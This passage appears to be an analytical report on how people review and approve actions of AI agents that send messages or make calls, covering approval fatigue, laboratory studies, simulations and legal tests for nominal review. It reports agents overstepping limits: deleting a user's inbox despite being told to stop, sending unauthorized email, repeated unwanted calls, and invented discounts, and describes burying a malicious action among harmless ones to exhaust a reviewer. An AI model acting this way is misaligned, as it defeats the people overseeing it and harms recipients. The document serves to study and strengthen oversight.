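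Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues tested the agent on 43 scripted calls with simulated customers. It passed 15 before they trained it and 40 afterward. All three failures were among the 21 calls that used a debt collection procedure unlike any in its training. On those 21 calls, the trained agent never used a sentence that didn't belong, but it sometimes skipped a required tool or recorded the wrong outcome. These are good results, though real debtors are less predictable than scripted ones. The researchers also found 11 defects in the document that defined the procedure, and their tests couldn't detect 3 of them because the tests came from the same document. So the people who approve the sentences should also have somebody check the rules for using them, without relying on the agent's test score.

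A fixed catalogue suits debt collection, where the law prescribes much of the conversation. It would be a poor fit for the AI interview, whose follow-up questions depend on what people say. It can also fail in an otherwise routine call. If a woman explains that her husband, the debtor, died last week, the agent can respond decently only if someone wrote a suitable reply in advance or gave it a way to transfer her to a human.

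For calls that need freer conversation, a user can approve what the agent may agree to without approving its exact words. The man with the dentist errand could let his agent accept a Friday appointment but require it to ask him before agreeing to anything else. Software could enforce this limit when the agent books through a separate tool. Enforcement is harder when the agent can commit him just by saying "yes", as in AI Rudder's example of the restaurant host who paused after "Tuesday at".

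### Per-message approval and standing authorization

The manager of the sales campaign could approve every email or give the agent a standing authorization. Reviewing emails to 5,000 prospects would take her about 46 hours at 33 seconds each, the median time with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. It would take about 23 hours at the speed of reviewers who saw only a short description, but they approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Sales emails may be quicker to judge than the study's requests to share files, but the work would still take days.

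During that time, she could catch an invented discount or an email to the wrong person before it did harm. But like the research-group leader with her secretary agent, she could still miss a pattern, such as men being offered better terms, and she would never see the prospects the agent left out.

Companies can already buy most of what they need for the other approach. One of OpenAI's ready-made examples is an agent that researches people who have inquired about a product and drafts follow-up emails to them, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about OpenAI’s new workspace agents*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that these agents ask before they send, edit or post anything by default, but whoever builds the agent can change this to "Never ask" for some apps. The agent can also run on a schedule or start when another program triggers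 it. With these settings, it could send emails every morning without anyone at the company reading one.

The builder can narrow the authorization with constraints, for example by allowing emails only to addresses at a particular domain. That works well for an agent that writes to colleagues but not for a sales campaign, whose prospects all have different domains. The constraints also limit only what the agent may ask an app to do, not the information that comes back. An agent that can't search for the word "confidential" may still find a confidential email through another search and use it in a sales pitch.

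A useful standing authorization for the campaign would add specific limits to an instruction like "sell accounting software to small firms in a friendly tone". The agent could contact only people who haven't opted out, quote only prices on the current list, and send each person at most one email and one reminder. The authorization would expire at the end of the month and pause automatically after, say, ten complaints. Software can easily enforce most of these limits. By setting them, a manager makes real decisions about messages before the agent writes them.

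She could also read a random sample before the rest go out, which would probably catch a frequent error but not a rare one. If the agent invents a discount in one email out of 50, a sample of 100 drafts will include at least one false offer about 87% of the time. If it does so in one out of 1,000, the sample will include no false offers about nine times out of ten, and around five customers will get an offer that the company never made.

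For rare mistakes, the manager could combine the two approaches and have the agent ask her only about emails that mention a price or make a promise. If there are 300 of these, reading them takes her less than three hours. The rule that selects them deserves as much scrutiny as the emails, because she will never see a false promise that the software doesn't recognize as a promise.

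## How well people review what agents propose

If the sales manager reads 300 emails before they go out, she protects her customers only to the extent that she notices the bad ones. Researchers have begun to measure how well people do this, but nearly all their evidence comes from programmers supervising coding agents, so applying it to messages and calls is an inference. The closest study asked ordinary people to judge a phone call and a public post, among other things.

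### Eighteen requests in a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant online. They all saw the same 18 proposed actions, described in plain language, as the assistant handled an inbox, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterward. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them.

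One group approved or denied every action. For another group, an AI model allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or sending information. The table shows how often people approved an unrequested action when the software prompted them to decide.

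| Unrequested action | Asked about every action (34 people) | AI model filtered the requests (44 people) | Set their own rules (23 to 31 people asked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
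| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

In Yan's study, the people who judged every action spent about eight seconds on each. They approved 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't refusing at random. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the bad approvals, because the whole study took about 11 minutes. Most of the unrequested actions look helpful. An action counts as "overreach" if the assigned task didn't require it, even if the participant would have welcomed it, as someone with a plane to catch might welcome a call to the airport.

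Participants were far more willing to approve the airport call, which might bother whoever answers the phone, than the post, which tells the public that the user's home is empty. This is what one would expect if people review an agent's requests with their own interests in mind. Two actions can't establish this, since the call also looks more useful than the post, but the difference is a reason to doubt that a user's approval protects the person the agent contacts.

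The rule-setters did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their rules blocked some other unrequested actions automatically, but 60% of the total still went ahead. Before the simulated day began, participants had also said what they wanted the assistant to do in particular examples. In 56 cases, a rule-setter was asked to approve an action they had earlier answered "never" to, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. The experiment doesn't show why. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed the difference.

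### Errors that look fine

Participants in Yan's study could at least read what the assistant wanted to do, but often a request looks right and contains a fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people with at least basic programming skills work with a coding agent in a laboratory. Each person did six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained an error but passed the task's automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds, so a customer who had been charged and fully refunded still appeared to owe money.

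Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had a result. In 65 of the 71 tasks they went beyond the required checks, but often only by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could have exposed the error, and in five of these they looked at it but missed what it meant. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

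Successful reviewers spent 10.8 minutes per task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed the error, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners fixed 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Working developers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, reports that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. A manager reviewing an email might similarly check that it is well written and has the customer's name right. She will probably feel that she has reviewed it, but she won't find an invented discount without opening the price list.

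Dissanayake and colleagues also gave each participant tasks in which the checks visibly failed. When a hidden error came right after such a failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent had done one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a manager who catches a false promise in an agent's email will read the next email closely but may relax after a single good one.

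### How often users say yes

People in experiments know they are being watched. The best numbers on ordinary use come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code traditionally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that answering these requests leads to approval fatigue, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that users approve 97% of the requests.

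The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that people review poorly, because a perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97 of every 100 requests were harmless. Anthropic says most of them are probably safe. A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 attempts (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier, software that decides which commands to block, stopped 937 of the same commands. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

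This looks like approval fatigue. The classifier's success rate stayed the same throughout, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to spot. But unless Anthropic assigned session lengths at random, people in long sessions may have been less careful from the start. The command was also disguised, and people would probably catch obvious ones more often. Anthropic used the numbers to justify making software review the default in its own product, so an independent replication would be useful.

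Users also change with experience. Blockchain News, summarizing an earlier Anthropic study of real usage, says that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* connects the interruptions to complex tasks and moments when something seems unusual. Perhaps these users have learned where their attention is useful, or perhaps interrupting is the only way left to stop the agent once they have switched off approval requests.

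For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software workers and surveyed 115 about their habits. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that using agents becomes pointless if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

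The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and many were recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, so the survey probably overstates how carefully people review requests. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Programmers see deletion as dangerous, but they may not see a polite email to a stranger that way.

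### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The reports include 158 cases of confirmed harm, and the others describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label the full set and checked its work.

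Zhong and colleagues found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, no review took place because the user had set the agent to run without asking, in many cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request left out information the user needed. A few reports had both problems.

An approval can mean little when the request doesn't make clear what the agent will do. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace a single word in a file. Codex asked permission to run a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, changed it and searched it for the old and new words. It also offered to stop asking about that editing command in future. A short request can be just as unclear. The routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code somebody has put in that file. An agent that contacts people creates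 the same problem if it asks to "send follow-up to customer" without showing the follow-up.

Public reports are biased toward failures of review, because nobody files one when a reviewer reads a request and rejects it. The 105 cases can therefore show how review fails, but not how often.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers' attention runs out, a company might do better by asking them to review fewer actions. Turan (2026) explores this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using a simulation with no human participants. Turan took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labeled each as safe, needing approval, or to be blocked. Software scored each action's risk from 0 to 100, with an AI model judging the unclear ones. Actions that score at or above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer, and the rest run without review.

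The reviewer gets worse as the work piles up. The chance that she catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews she has done and C is her capacity. If C is 25, she catches everything for the first 25 reviews. After that she loses two percentage points with each review until the 65th, and from then on she catches one dangerous action in five.

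Dangerous actions can get through in two ways, because the software may never send them to her or because she may approve them. The share that gets through is

(M + Σ(1 − r(ℓ))) / D

where D is the number of dangerous actions, M is the number that ran without review, and the sum runs over the dangerous ones she did review, each at its place in the queue. A lower threshold reduces M, but it also adds harmless actions to the queue and so raises ℓ.

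| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 does more good if she sees 80 of the 125 actions than if she sees all of them. Turan states that this result follows directly from the assumed decline and needs a study of real people to confirm it.

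This result also depends on two conditions. First, the software must be somewhat able to tell harmless actions from dangerous ones. If it chose actions for review at random, reviewing everything would be best even in this model, because an exhausted reviewer still catches one in five dangerous actions. Second, the actions must arrive in an order that nobody controls. If the reviewer could take the riskiest first, more reviews at the end of the day could not undo the benefit of the earlier ones. A manager can sort a queue of emails this way, but the user of an agent that asks permission for one action at a time can't.

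The simulation's specific numbers shouldn't be applied to other work. By those numbers, a click-to-send worker who spends 1.8 seconds on each text would use up a capacity of 25 in 45 seconds and be down to one in five within two minutes. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, even after a long break.

Turan's model can also describe an attack in which someone tries to get a malicious action approved by surrounding it with harmless ones. If the software sends 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the software sends only 26% of them, the attack never succeeds until there are about 100. The same problem can arise in a sales campaign without an attacker, because hundreds of harmless emails may come before one that makes a false promise.

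Deciding which actions count as dangerous is itself difficult. Turan had an AI model label the actions while playing three reviewers, whose labels agreed only moderately. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one labeled 45 safe. Real sales managers and the people they write to would probably disagree at least as much about which emails are acceptable.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

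In Turan's model, the reviewer could in principle start fresh the next morning, but Mitchell and colleagues describe longer-lasting damage. Their position paper, which reports no experiment of its own, extends a 1983 observation about automation to AI agents. Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is to step in when it fails. Later research has documented automation bias and found that people stop watching machines that usually work.

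Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents combine these problems. Good oversight requires attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the task. Studies of long-term AI users suggest that AI use weakens those abilities, so people gradually get worse at supervising agents as they do it. Developers also train models on human feedback, so if people carelessly approve poor work, later models could learn to produce more of it. The paper recommends pausing deliberately at important points, rotating reviewers, training them to recognize their own fatigue, and keeping their skills in use.

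The claim about long-term decline has the weakest support. Some of the evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays, and the paper describes part of it as early. Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers catch more errors, which supports the idea that losing skill would matter. However, they didn't find that people who regularly delegate work to agents were worse reviewers, and a single session can't show whether skill declines over time.

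People who review an agent's messages mostly risk losing their knowledge of the recipients. After an agent has written to all her customers for a year, a sales manager will still know how to read an email, but she may forget which customers complained about the last price increase and approve a cheerful email to them about the next one.

### When review works

People can review an agent's proposals well when they have something worth reading. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans come up less often, are written for people to read and determine much of what the agent does next. Users may reject a plan because they have thought of something better, not because it is dangerous, so the 39% isn't a rate of caught errors, but it does show that the same people are willing to say no.

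Better information helps in controlled tests too, as it did with Hossain and colleagues' approval screens. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of hidden errors in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They didn't check more often in the second half, but they found the error in more of their checks. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure of "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". A manager doesn't get this kind of feedback if she never hears from the customers her emails annoyed.

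*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites earlier work by Shao and colleagues, in which people and agents working together outperformed agents working alone. This supports keeping people involved, but it concerns how well the task gets done, and the task could be writing sales emails that nobody wants.

Asking people for approval less often isn't enough by itself to improve their reviews. In Yan's experiment, participants who had an AI model filter their approval requests answered ten instead of 18, and they approved slightly more of the actions they hadn't asked for. The ten requests contained the same information, presented in the same way, as they would have without the filter. The session may also have been too short for the extra eight requests to tire anyone.

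Zhong and colleagues propose changing both how many decisions people make and what they see. Their system, YoloFS, lets a coding agent run commands without asking about each one. It still asks the user about access to sensitive files, such as those that hold login keys, and it holds back changes to files until the end. The user then sees a list of what the agent changed and accepts or rejects it. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required less from the user, and the agent succeeded just as often. In 11 further tests, the researchers hid a destructive side effect in the task. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage remained on the list for the user to spot.

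A queue of unsent emails could work in the same way, with one list that shows every recipient, price and promise. But YoloFS lets the agent try something, look at the result and undo it, whereas an agent can't find out how a customer will react to an email without sending it.

### From code to strangers

Some differences between code and messages should make messages easier to review. A beginner can't find an error in code he barely understands, but anyone can read an email. A reviewer can catch a false price with one look at the price list. Even if people miss more than half of the hidden errors in a ten-line function, they may do quite well at reviewing a four-sentence email about accounting software.

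Other differences make messages harder to review than code. Code often fails visibly, and the laboratory results suggest that this is when people start paying attention, but a tactless message causes no error on the sender's screen. A programmer who approves the wrong command may also lose his own files, which gives him a reason to be careful, while a sales manager who approves a pushy email loses very little because the recipient is the one bothered. If people click through requests even when their own work is at stake, there is little reason to expect more care when a mistake would affect someone else.

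The findings apply least to phone calls. In all these studies, reviewers had something to look at before it took effect, but a live conversation doesn't give them that chance. The closest result is that 88% of people approved the call to the airport, but they were deciding whether to call, not what to say.

### Where a person could have stopped it

The known incidents are documented in little detail, and the accounts rarely include what the user saw before the agent acted. They are still useful for considering whether better review would have helped.

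Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. No stranger received anything, but an agent that ignores such an instruction when deleting messages could also ignore it when sending them. She was paying attention and intervened, so a more careful reviewer would have done no better. Connecting the agent to her email account with permission to read but not delete would have prevented the deletions.

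The assistant Instinct sent another person an email without authorization. An approval step just before sending could have stopped it, provided that the email software enforced the step instead of relying on the agent to ask. It is less certain that the user would have refused. Many of Yan's participants would have let the email through if it looked helpful.

Requiring approval before the first call would not have stopped the bot that kept phoning a contact center to cancel a subscription, because the user wanted that call. Checking with him would have been useful right after it, when the company had refused to cancel by phone. If the bot had been required to tell him about the refusal and wait for his reply before calling again, the contact center would not have received the later calls.

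The woman who is suing three law firms says their AI agent kept trying to sell her legal services after she repeatedly said no. If that is right, requiring a person to approve the script could not have prevented it, because the problem was how the agent responded to her answer. A person listening to the call could have ended it at the first "no", while someone reading the transcript the next morning could only have stopped the agent from calling her again.

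## Telling real oversight from nominal review

A company can respond to incidents like these by hiring a reviewer, and its records will then show that a human approved every message. The review is nominal if it is recorded but cannot, or in practice does not, change what goes out. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight". A court or regulator that sees only the company's records needs a test that nominal review would fail.

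### The skeptical argument

A skeptic would say that nobody can write such a test. Every automated system depends on a human act somewhere, even if somebody only switched it on. Human involvement can range continuously from that act to typing each text, and a worker might press a button for every message, every ten messages or every thousand. The law has no good reason to treat ten differently from eleven, so any threshold a legislator chooses will be arbitrary. Companies can also meet any threshold by adding clicks, for example by hiring people to press a button once or twice for each text.

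American telephone law offers several reasons to doubt that counting human acts can establish real oversight. In *Duran*, the Second Circuit used the example of an "on" switch to argue that clicking isn't dialing, but the example equally supports not counting human acts at all. The Supreme Court declined in a footnote to say how much automation is too much, and under the P2P Alliance ruling one press per text may be enough human involvement.

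### Measuring what the person can change

Counting a reviewer's actions can't show whether oversight is real, but a test can measure what the reviewer is able to change. Suppose a firm replaced its reviewer with a machine that pressed "send" whenever a message appeared. If every recipient would still get the same message at the same time, the reviewer was contributing nothing. Zero contribution is a natural threshold for calling review nominal, and the firm would still be at zero after adding a second click, because the machine could click twice.

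Reviewers who contribute anything at all do so to varying degrees, so any threshold for real oversight will be partly arbitrary. Speed limits are also partly arbitrary, but they still separate careful drivers from reckless ones fairly well.

The comparison with a machine needs adjusting, though. An attentive reviewer changes nothing in a week when the agent makes no mistakes, so a test has to show what she would do with a bad message. Counting changes isn't enough either, because deleting every tenth message at random helps nobody. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that "reduces occurrence and severity of harms", and includes the risks that human intervention itself introduces. Somebody also has to decide which harms count. If a reviewer catches every wrong price but approves messages to people who have opted out, she protects the company, but her review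 is only nominal for those people.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has identified nominal review in hiring. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers who gave hiring managers automated scores for job candidates. Most of these employers believed that their managers were making the decisions. In the ICO's case study, a manager is trained to review every score but only glances at "red" candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though other candidates in the same process may get a proper review. Counting clicks would not have revealed this difference, because the count would have included one human act for each candidate.

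So the reply refutes the claim that any test must count acts. Whether it gives a regulator a usable test depends on how well reading time, planted errors, rejections and authority can be measured.

### Reading time

A 40-word text takes 10 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so one person can read at most 360 an hour. If a single worker's account sent 3,000 such texts in an hour, the worker had 1.2 seconds for each and can't have read most of them in full. The company would need nine workers to read them all.

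Reviewers with far more training have worked just as fast. Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents described by ProPublica. The system let them reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Two Cigna members have sued, alleging that the company failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that California requires, The Hospitalist reports. If the average is right, a doctor's sign-off on a denial is very weak evidence that the doctor considered the claim.

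Reading time is less informative when the text barely changes. A click-to-send worker who reads the template in the morning doesn't have to reread it for each of 3,000 messages, though she should still check the name and anything else the software filled in. In the sales campaign, where the model writes a new text for every message, a reviewer would need the full 10 seconds.

Review requires enough time on the screen, but that time doesn't prove a worker read a text, since she can leave it open while she watches television. An average can also hide texts she had no time to read. If she sends 99 texts at one second each and takes a 15-minute coffee break with the next one open, her average is about 10 seconds. An auditor should instead measure the share of texts that were open for less time than a person needs to read them.

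The ICO's *Human review*, which lists controls for organizations that use AI, calls for a "manageable caseload" and enough time but gives no number. US federal rules in the eCFR do set a number for people who examine cell samples for signs of cancer. Each person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than an eight-hour workday, which works out to 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit applies to each person's combined work at all laboratories. Employers may not use it as a performance target, and a supervisor must set an individual limit for each person based on her performance.

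The limit on slides has changed with technology. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that when the Food and Drug Administration approved the first device to help people screen slides, in 2003, it set the maximum at 200 slides a day. A similar device five years later had a limit of 170. A regulator who capped texts at 360 an hour would face the same pressure to change the limit when a vendor claimed that its software highlights the risky words.

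### Planted errors

A company can test whether a reviewer notices mistakes by planting some in her queue. If it plants 50 bad messages and she stops 12, her detection rate is 24%. The sample is small, so the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 37%, but even at the top of that range she misses most of them. For a reviewer who caught 45 of the 50, the interval would be about 79% to 96%. The software has to intercept any planted message she approves, or real customers will receive false offers.

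*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for calibrating AI judgment in science. Someone independently establishes the right answer, keeps a verified copy, introduces one known error, and records the time taken. The procedure also compares a neutral condition with an explicit instruction to audit. That comparison would be useful for message reviewers too, because a worker who knows she is being tested will probably read more carefully than usual. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", which gives reviewers deliberately misleading information, as an optional measure, but its wording is unclear about when they should get it.

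The planted errors should have clear answers, such as a price that isn't on the list or a recipient who has opted out. Tactlessness is harder to score. Even in Turan's simulation, the majority view of three AI reviewers matched the author's own risk labels only 74% of the time. Some errors should be impossible to spot from the message alone, because Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing only outputs doesn't reliably catch an AI system's mistakes. For example, a reviewer can't see that an email offers a refund to the wrong customer unless she can open the customer's record. If she misses such errors because her employer hasn't given her access to the record, the employer is at fault.

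A reviewer who rejects everything catches 50 errors out of 50. The company therefore also has to record how many good messages she stops.

### Rejections

A low rejection rate alone can't distinguish a good agent from an inattentive reviewer. Suppose reviewers at two companies each check 10,000 messages and reject 48, all of them bad, for a rejection rate of 0.48%. If the first company's agent wrote 200 bad messages, its reviewer caught 24% of them and let 152 go out. If the second company's agent wrote only 50, its reviewer caught 96% and let two go out.

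Planted errors can be used to measure what share of bad messages each reviewer catches. Dividing the 48 rejections by that share gives an estimate of 200 bad messages at one company and 50 at the other. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and the rejections are correct. Under those conditions, it gives a rough estimate of how many bad messages reached customers, which the rejection count alone barely indicates.

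Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says that the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, wanted companies' monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. The second condition matters because a reviewer who always agrees with an excellent agent may be doing her job. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also recommends checking rejection and correction rates, but warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight and should be accompanied by a review of actual cases.

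*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would require reviewers to record a reason whether they agree or disagree. At hundreds of messages an hour, they would soon paste in the same sentence every time. The paper's proposal to audit a sample of agreements is more practical, and cancer screening again provides a model. Laboratories have a second qualified person recheck 10% of the cases the first called negative, including some from higher-risk patients, before reporting those patients' results. A 10% check of 3,000 approved texts would take a second person 50 minutes.

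The same work suggests having people form their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. For example, a sales manager could decide whether the company should contact a customer at all before the software shows her a well-written draft.

### Authority

A reviewer who has time to read a message and can spot what is wrong with it may still approve it because refusing would cost her too much money. Suppose a worker earns two cents for each text she sends. She makes $60 an hour if she sends 3,000. If she reads each one first, she can send at most 360 an hour and make $7.20, and she makes less if she refuses any.

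Auditors can check pay and discipline records to see whether workers who refuse more messages earn less, get fewer shifts or lose their jobs. The message log shows whether refusals had any effect. If a worker refused 100 texts and 95 went out anyway because somebody else approved them, she had little authority. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends this kind of retrospective analysis of whether reviewers could change outcomes, and raises the question of whether their organization protects them when they exercise independent judgment.

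The ICO expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decision-making, and wants job descriptions to reflect their reporting lines. But a company can easily write such a description without giving reviewers that influence. The EU's directive on platform work gives reviewers firmer protection. It requires companies that organize work through digital platforms to give the people who oversee their automated decisions the authority to override those decisions. It also protects those people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. Member states have until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. It concerns decisions about the platforms' own workers, so it wouldn't protect someone who refuses to send a campaign's text, but a law on outbound messages could copy its wording.

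### The five arrangements compared

The upper half of the table gives the legal tests, and the lower half gives the four measures. The lower entries are judgments drawn from the basic facts of each arrangement, since nobody has planted errors in these cases.

| Test | AI interview | Click-to-send texting | Soundboard call | Dentist errand | Sales campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person dial or send each one? (2020 ruling) | Yes | Yes, if a press counts | Yes | No | No |
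| Is there an autodialer? (*Duguid*) | Only if software generated the numbers | No | No | No | No, unless the agent generates numbers |
| Does the artificial or prerecorded voice rule apply? | Yes | No | Yes | Only if a clinic uses a mobile number | No |
| Is the human's part meaningful? (ICO draft) | No | No | Yes, if she can change the outcome | No | No |
| Time to review what the recipient gets | None | 1.2 seconds | The whole call | None | None |
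| Would the person catch a planted error? | Not in the conversation | Rarely | Probably | No | Not in a message |
| What can the person reject? | A call before it starts | A text, if she may skip it | A clip or the rest of the call | Nothing, unless the agent asks | The whole campaign |
| What does refusing cost? | Perhaps a missed dialing quota | Pay, if she earns by the text | Perhaps a missed sales target | Nothing | Sales |

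The ICO's draft gives the same result as the measures in every column, as expected given their similar criteria. But the draft rarely applies to contacts like these, and the telephone rules that do apply don't take the quality of review into account.

If the texting company gave its workers 10 seconds per message, a working skip button and an hourly wage, recipients would be better off. These measures would cost the company a lot of money but would not change its position under telephone law.

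The measures can disagree with a consent requirement without being defective. The soundboard worker does well on the measures if she handles one call at a time, but her employer still needs the recipient's consent, because even an attentive worker can't decide for people whether they want calls that play recordings.

These measures don't work well for the dentist errand, because a man who found planted errors in his own assistant's work would reasonably stop using it. The assistant's developer could instead test its approval screen on volunteers, as Hossain and colleagues did with theirs, and publish how many unwanted calls the volunteers approved.

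### Gaming, cost and surveillance

Firms would train their reviewers to pass any test that uses planted errors. Some of that training would be welcome, since checking every price against the list is part of the job. It becomes a problem when the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. A company that chose its own might use spelling mistakes and report a detection rate of 95%. An outside auditor should choose the errors, preferably from messages that recipients complained about, and change them often.

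Using several measures together also makes gaming them harder. A worker who has to reject 2% of messages can reject every fiftieth, but she would then catch only about 2% of the planted errors. If she rejects anything that looks slightly odd, she will catch more of them but also stop many good messages. These measures don't work against a firm that falsifies its logs, which is a matter for ordinary fraud law.

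The time needed to read every message grows with the number of messages, so small senders have a weaker case than mass senders for objecting to a rule that people read them all. At ten seconds per message, a dental clinic that sends 40 reminders a day can read them in under seven minutes, while a campaign that sends a million texts would need almost 2,800 hours. The rule is a heavy burden mainly for mass senders, who also have the most to gain from nominal review.

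A small sender will find it harder to learn from planted errors. If the clinic plants ten and its receptionist catches two, the 95% confidence interval for the receptionist's catch rate runs from about 6% to 51%, which is too wide to be much use. The software vendor could pool results from all its customers to learn how well people review with its product, though not how well this receptionist does. The clinic would also have to work out what the rules require. ICO (2026), a draft impact assessment, acknowledges evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

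The objection about workers is more serious. To measure reading time, a company has to record how long each employee looks at each message, and it can use the same log to discipline the slowest. Planted errors can make employees feel that their employer is trying to trap them. The platform work directive bars digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring in ways that put "undue pressure" on their workers, but a texting company's ordinary employees may have no such protection.

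The cancer screening rules suggest a better use for the results. Under those rules, a supervisor sets each person's workload limit based on her performance and reassesses it at least every six months. A texting company could similarly give a worker who misses too many planted errors fewer messages per hour, without cutting her pay. It could also tell staff that planted errors exist, record times only for a sample, and keep the results from whoever decides on bonuses. A company that won't accept such conditions shouldn't get credit for its reviewers.

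### Protection without a reviewer

All of these measures concern a person who works for the sender. Recipients might reasonably prefer protections that don't depend on that person: a consent requirement, disclosure that AI is involved, a limit on the number of contacts, a way to stop further contact, and someone they can sue.

These safeguards have large advantages over human review. Even an attentive reviewer doesn't know whether a stranger wants to be called. The National Consumer Law Center quotes the wireless industry's trade association as saying that 74% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats regard political texts as a nuisance or spam. A worker could correct every name in those texts and leave the recipients just as annoyed. A recipient can also check some of the safeguards herself. If she replies STOP and gets another text, she has evidence on her phone, but she can't find out how long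 a worker looked at a screen.

The details of opt-out rules can weaken them considerably. According to National Law Review (2026), the FCC adopted new rules on September 30, 2026, on how people withdraw consent to robocalls and robotexts, and the rules take effect on November 25. A company may choose certain automated opt-out methods, such as a reply containing one of seven standard words, and ignore requests made in any other way, provided that it discloses the method in each message. A company that chooses the seven-word method could therefore ignore the reply "Please leave me alone," which a human reader would recognize as a request to opt out.

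Companies also have up to ten business days to act on a request, so one that texts daily could send about 14 more messages, even though software could stop them at once. The FCC is considering a shorter deadline, such as seven business days. If someone opts out of marketing, the company must stop all its marketing robocalls and robotexts to that person, but an opt-out from one kind of informational message need not affect the others. The limit on volume, three messages over three days for each event, is narrower still and covers fraud and security alerts that banks may send without consent. And since most AI agents aren't autodialers under *Duguid*, the texts in the sales campaign may fall outside the new opt-out rules.

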